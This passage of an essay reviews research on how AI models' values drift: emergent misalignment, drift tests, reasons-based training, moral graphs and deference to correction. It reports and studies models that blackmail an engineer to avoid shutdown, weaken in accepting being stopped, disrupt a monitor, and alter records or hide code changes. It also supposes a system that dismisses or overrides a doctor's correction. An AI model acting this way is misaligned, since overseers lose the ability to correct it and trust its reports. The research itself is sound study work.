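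Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave manipulative or deceptive answers on unrelated topics. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in GPT-4.1 just by training it on unpopular aesthetic tastes. The average of four measures of misbehaviour, including untruthful answers and willingness to frame a colleague, rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

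Training the affected model on 2,000 harmless examples brought the average back down to between 0.05 and 0.08. General-knowledge questions worked about as well as sound medical advice. Such questions teach little about right and wrong, so the model had probably kept its old moral distinctions and stopped acting on them. Tagade and colleagues suggest that the original training destabilises a model's character instead of giving it a new one. When asked "Who are you?" a hundred times, most of the affected models often failed to name their developer.

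On this reading, emergent misalignment isn't reclassification, though a patient would notice little difference. Training on harmless data was also less reliable at preventing misalignment than at reversing it. When one model was first trained on sound financial advice, later training on risky financial advice made it worse than the risky advice alone would have.

### Measuring drift

Developers often change a model after testing it, and a business may then retrain it on its own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a way to detect whether such changes alter a model's dispositions. Kaplan asks the model a fixed set of questions before and after a change. Just as laboratories check a scale before trusting its readings, he asks each version every question twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance.

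One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model turns down chances to expand its own resources or role. Another set tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Kaplan retrained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and compared each resulting model with the one trained only on correct answers.

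When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, the rate at which the model declined self-serving options fell by about 21 percentage points if it answered immediately. The rate fell by only about 5 points if the model first reasoned for 256 tokens (a few sentences).

| Reasoning allowed, in tokens | Drop with 75% harmful answers | Drop with 100% harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | 39.8 |
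| 256 | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| 1,024 | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 4,096 | 4.4 | 16.9 |

The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on a setting that operators often change to save money. In another run without reasoning, the drop was 30 points instead of 21, so the exact figures are less reliable than they look, but reasoning made a large difference every time.

Kaplan describes the reasoning as hiding the drift, but it wasn't hiding bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One could equally say that the reasoning corrected the answer. If a hospital's system always reasons first, patients receive the corrected answer. This protection is limited, because the drift appeared even with full reasoning once 90% of the training answers were harmful.

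In this case, a little reasoning moved a model back towards its earlier values, the opposite of what people fear reasoning will do. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to regain its influence. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to remove some of the drift, so part of the effect may not depend on the content of the reasoning.

Kaplan also read the model's activations. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its level in the model trained only on harmful answers, even though the model's answers after full reasoning had hardly changed. Such readings can give early warning, but they can also raise false alarms. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, without making the model behave worse.

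Kaplan studied only two small models, which he deliberately retrained, so his figures don't predict the effect of a large jump in capability. But researchers could use the same method to compare a system with a much more capable successor.

### Giving every version the same cases

Retesting every new version on the hospital's recorded cases would show which verdicts had changed. It could also catch changes between announced releases. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

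A single retest would produce many false alarms, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In other research that Kaplan cites, one version of GPT changed 2.8% of its answers when the researchers asked again, and another changed 7%. At those rates, an unchanged model would give different verdicts on 84 to 210 of 3,000 moral cases. If the hospital asked about each case ten times in each test, it could distinguish cases where the verdicts vary within a test from cases where they had changed from ten of "treatment" to ten of "harm".

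The hospital should also keep its old grader. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel out when it judges both versions, so the grader needn't be as capable as the system. The old grader wouldn't share the rebuilt system's new view of patients, but it would still miss any change that fell entirely within its blind spots.

Retesting might also help to identify how a divergence arose. Suppose the new version of a model calls an amputation "harm" where the old version called it "treatment". Developers could have the new version judge the old version's written description of the case, and separately retest it with its reasoning switched off. If the old version's description restores the verdict "treatment", the new version has probably changed how it describes cases. If only switching off the reasoning restores it, the reasoning probably caused the change. If neither does, its rule for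 classifying cases may have changed. The diagnosis would be rough, since a capable model uses its own knowledge to interpret any description it reads.

Each round would also need newly written cases, because the old records never separate a stopped heart from a dead brain.

### Keeping several readings of a concept

Stuart Armstrong proposed concept extrapolation as a remedy for model splintering. It is meant to keep a system from settling on one rule too early. Armstrong was working on it at the company Aligned AI when AXRP interviewed him.

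One way to detect and limit divergence is to have a system learn several rules at once. Each rule has to fit all the labels, but training also rewards different answers on unlabeled cases. In the hospital, one rule might define killing by what happens to the heart and another by what happens to the brain. Both give the same answers for all the old records but different answers for the brain poison, so the system sends the poison case to a doctor and drops whichever rule got it wrong.

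If each answer halves the list, ten answers are enough to choose among about a thousand rules, but not among the 2⁹²⁴ in the earlier example. The method therefore needs a short list that already contains something close to the doctors' concept. If every rule on the list is about the heart, they will all give the same result for the poison, and the system won't ask anyone about it.

Developers could have a planner reject any plan that breaks even one of a set of rules. That would block some dangerous plans, along with many good ones. A planner that searches millions of plans may still find a bad one that breaks none of the rules.

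Armstrong's newer work on value generalisation is more ambitious. *Value generalisation theory of change* treats many well-known AI failures, including Goodhart problems, as failures to extend a concept to a new setting. Armstrong wants a system to detect when a case is unfamiliar and identify the relevant concepts, so that it can ask a person a useful question. Over time, it would need less help to extend the concepts correctly.

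This research programme has not yet produced a finished method. A companion post, also called *Value generalisation theory of change*, accepts that a system could recognise which course people would consider best without following it, so developers would have to build that ability into the system's goals.

### Similarities that people would recognise

Developers can also try to influence which cases a system treats as similar. Suppose a system rates how bad a new act is by averaging its ratings of known acts, weighted by similarity. It rates a lethal injection at 100 and a careless overdose that ruins the liver at 40. The new act is giving someone a poison that destroys the brain but leaves the heart beating. If the system gives the injection 80% of the weight and the overdose 20%, the poisoning gets a rating of 88. If it compares acts mainly by their effect on the heart and reverses those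 weights, the poisoning gets only 52.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a system learn human morals. They asked people to rate the morality of 50 acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and to judge how similar the acts were. They then obtained similarities between the acts from about 20 language models and gave each model's set to a simple learning program. The program learned from feedback on 25 of the acts, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The closer its similarities were to people's, the more moral its choices were, with a correlation of 0.63.

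Wynn and colleagues also hoped that human-like similarities would make the learning itself safer, but the evidence for this is weaker. By one measure, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more immoral actions while learning about morality. When language models chose the acts themselves, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.10. Nearly all of their choices were good, so this test was too easy to show how much human-like similarities would help a very capable system.

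A system's judgments of how similar acts are may be most useful as a warning of redescription. If an upgrade led the system to judge a lethal injection more like deleting a file than like other killings, a hospital using the system could discover this by asking it to compare the acts, perhaps before any verdict changed.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

If de Font-Reaulx is right that a system can infer unobserved values from people's reasons, developers should teach it reasons along with labels.

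Anthropic tested this idea on a problem it had reported in 2025. Models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this in its own models. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, concludes that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

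*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary by Clauday, reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that the rate fell to 3% when the responses also included ethical deliberation. It also says that 3 million tokens of "difficult advice", in which the model helps a user facing a dilemma, gave Anthropic about the same benefit as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The lesson had therefore carried over to a different kind of case, since in the test the model faces the temptation itself.

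Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The company says, in a passage reposted by MarketNews, that this can reduce such misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. According to the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), models that started out better aligned than others stayed so through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic has since published cases of agents altering records and hiding code changes in simulated work.

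An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) more directly addresses the problem that many rules fit the same labels. They trained models first on documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen first. Developers can therefore use such documents, without adding labels, to influence which of the fitting rules a model learns.

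Reasons may help less when a system revises its own categories, because a verdict that rests on a reason is open to argument. Suppose the doctors explain that killing is wrong because it deprives a patient of future life. The system might then conclude that killing a patient with only an hour to live is almost harmless. The doctors would reject that conclusion but might struggle to explain why it is wrong.

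The essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes part of philosophy as working out how human concepts apply to unusual cases. If an AI system did this the way thoughtful people would, it might revise its moral categories in ways those people could accept. But developers would have to teach it this skill too, and would find it hard to check the skill in the cases where people most needed the system's help.

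### Extending human judgement

Weak-to-strong generalisation imitates the problem of supervising a system whose answers people can't check, by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023, using a model at about the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. They measured how much of the gap between the two the student recovered:

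share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. On language tasks, students generally did better than their supervisors. When the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, GPT-4 as the student performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The method did worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to moral judgement among those tested.

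The formula requires correct labels, so the approach is more promising for questions of fact than for moral cases beyond human judgement. In those moral cases, developers couldn't tell whether a student had corrected the doctors' mistakes or replaced the doctors' concept of killing with its own.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an attempt to collect better judgements from people. A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should answer a difficult message, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to and writes up the answer as a "values card". The card is more specific than a word like "autonomy". It might include looking for ways to help the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

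Participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser in that context. A value counts as wiser if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it clarifies what mattered about the other. Each comparison becomes an arrow from one value to a wiser one, and these arrows form a moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, even though nobody had identified those people as experts.

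Unlike a list of labels, a moral graph records which changes of mind people regard as learning. If the hospital's system revised its idea of consent, developers could check whether the revision followed the graph's arrows or went against them. However, participants compared values in situations they already understood, and their approval of the process doesn't show that a model trained on the result would behave well. Klingefjord and colleagues left that training to later work.

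### Deferring to correction

Any of these methods can miss something, so developers also want a system to accept correction after it goes wrong. If the hospital's system proposes the brain poison but withdraws the plan when a doctor objects, the patient survives, even though nobody foresaw the case. Correction works this way regardless of what caused the mistake.

But the system first has to recognise a correction. It learns what counts as "correction" and "deference" from examples, just as it learned "killing", and these categories can diverge in the same ways:

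- The same rule meets new cases: the system learned to stop when a doctor says "stop", but it now runs as a thousand copies, and the doctor has spoken to only one of them.
- The system redescribes old cases: it comes to model a doctor's objection as a product of tiredness and bad wording, and files it under "noise".
- The system revises the rule by reasoning: it decides that the purpose of correction is to prevent mistakes, judges this objection to be a mistake, and overrides it out of what it regards as deference.

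Kaplan's experiment suggests that training on an unrelated subject can weaken a model's deference. He trained a model on medical advice. When at least three-quarters of the answers were harmful, the model accepted being stopped or modified 10 to 20 points less often with reasoning off. Tagade and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes also made it more willing to disrupt a monitor. If deference can weaken along with other values, developers can't rely on it as an independent safeguard.

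The rule "stop when told to" may be easier to keep stable than most moral categories. It covers less ground than "do no harm", so developers can test it more thoroughly, and they can enforce part of it from outside the system. A switch that cuts the power will work whatever the system believes, as long as the system can't reach it. A hospital using the system can also require a doctor's signature before any plan goes ahead, although a system that manipulates doctors could get them to sign.

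A system that defers to human corrections will also accept mistaken ones. Slaveholders in 1750, for example, would have told an AI system to go back to calling the seizure of an African "trade".

### How the methods match the routes

| Method | Same rule, new cases | Redescription of old cases | Revision by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting side effects of training | Weak help in choosing what to test | No direct help | No direct help |
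| Drift tests and repeated cases | Only for kinds of case in the tests | Good for recorded cases | Good if developers test with reasoning on and off |
| Several readings of a concept | Good if one of the readings is right | Can flag a concept that has split | Little help |
| Human-like similarities | Helped in a small experiment | May give early warning | Little help |
| Teaching reasons | Best experimental support | May help if the reasons survive translation | Could help or harm |
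| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Promising where people can check answers later | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moral graph | May guide answers in similar contexts | Little help | Records which revisions people endorse |
| Deference to correction | Limits damage if the system recognises the correction | Limits damage unless "correction" changes too | Limits damage unless the system argues itself out of it |
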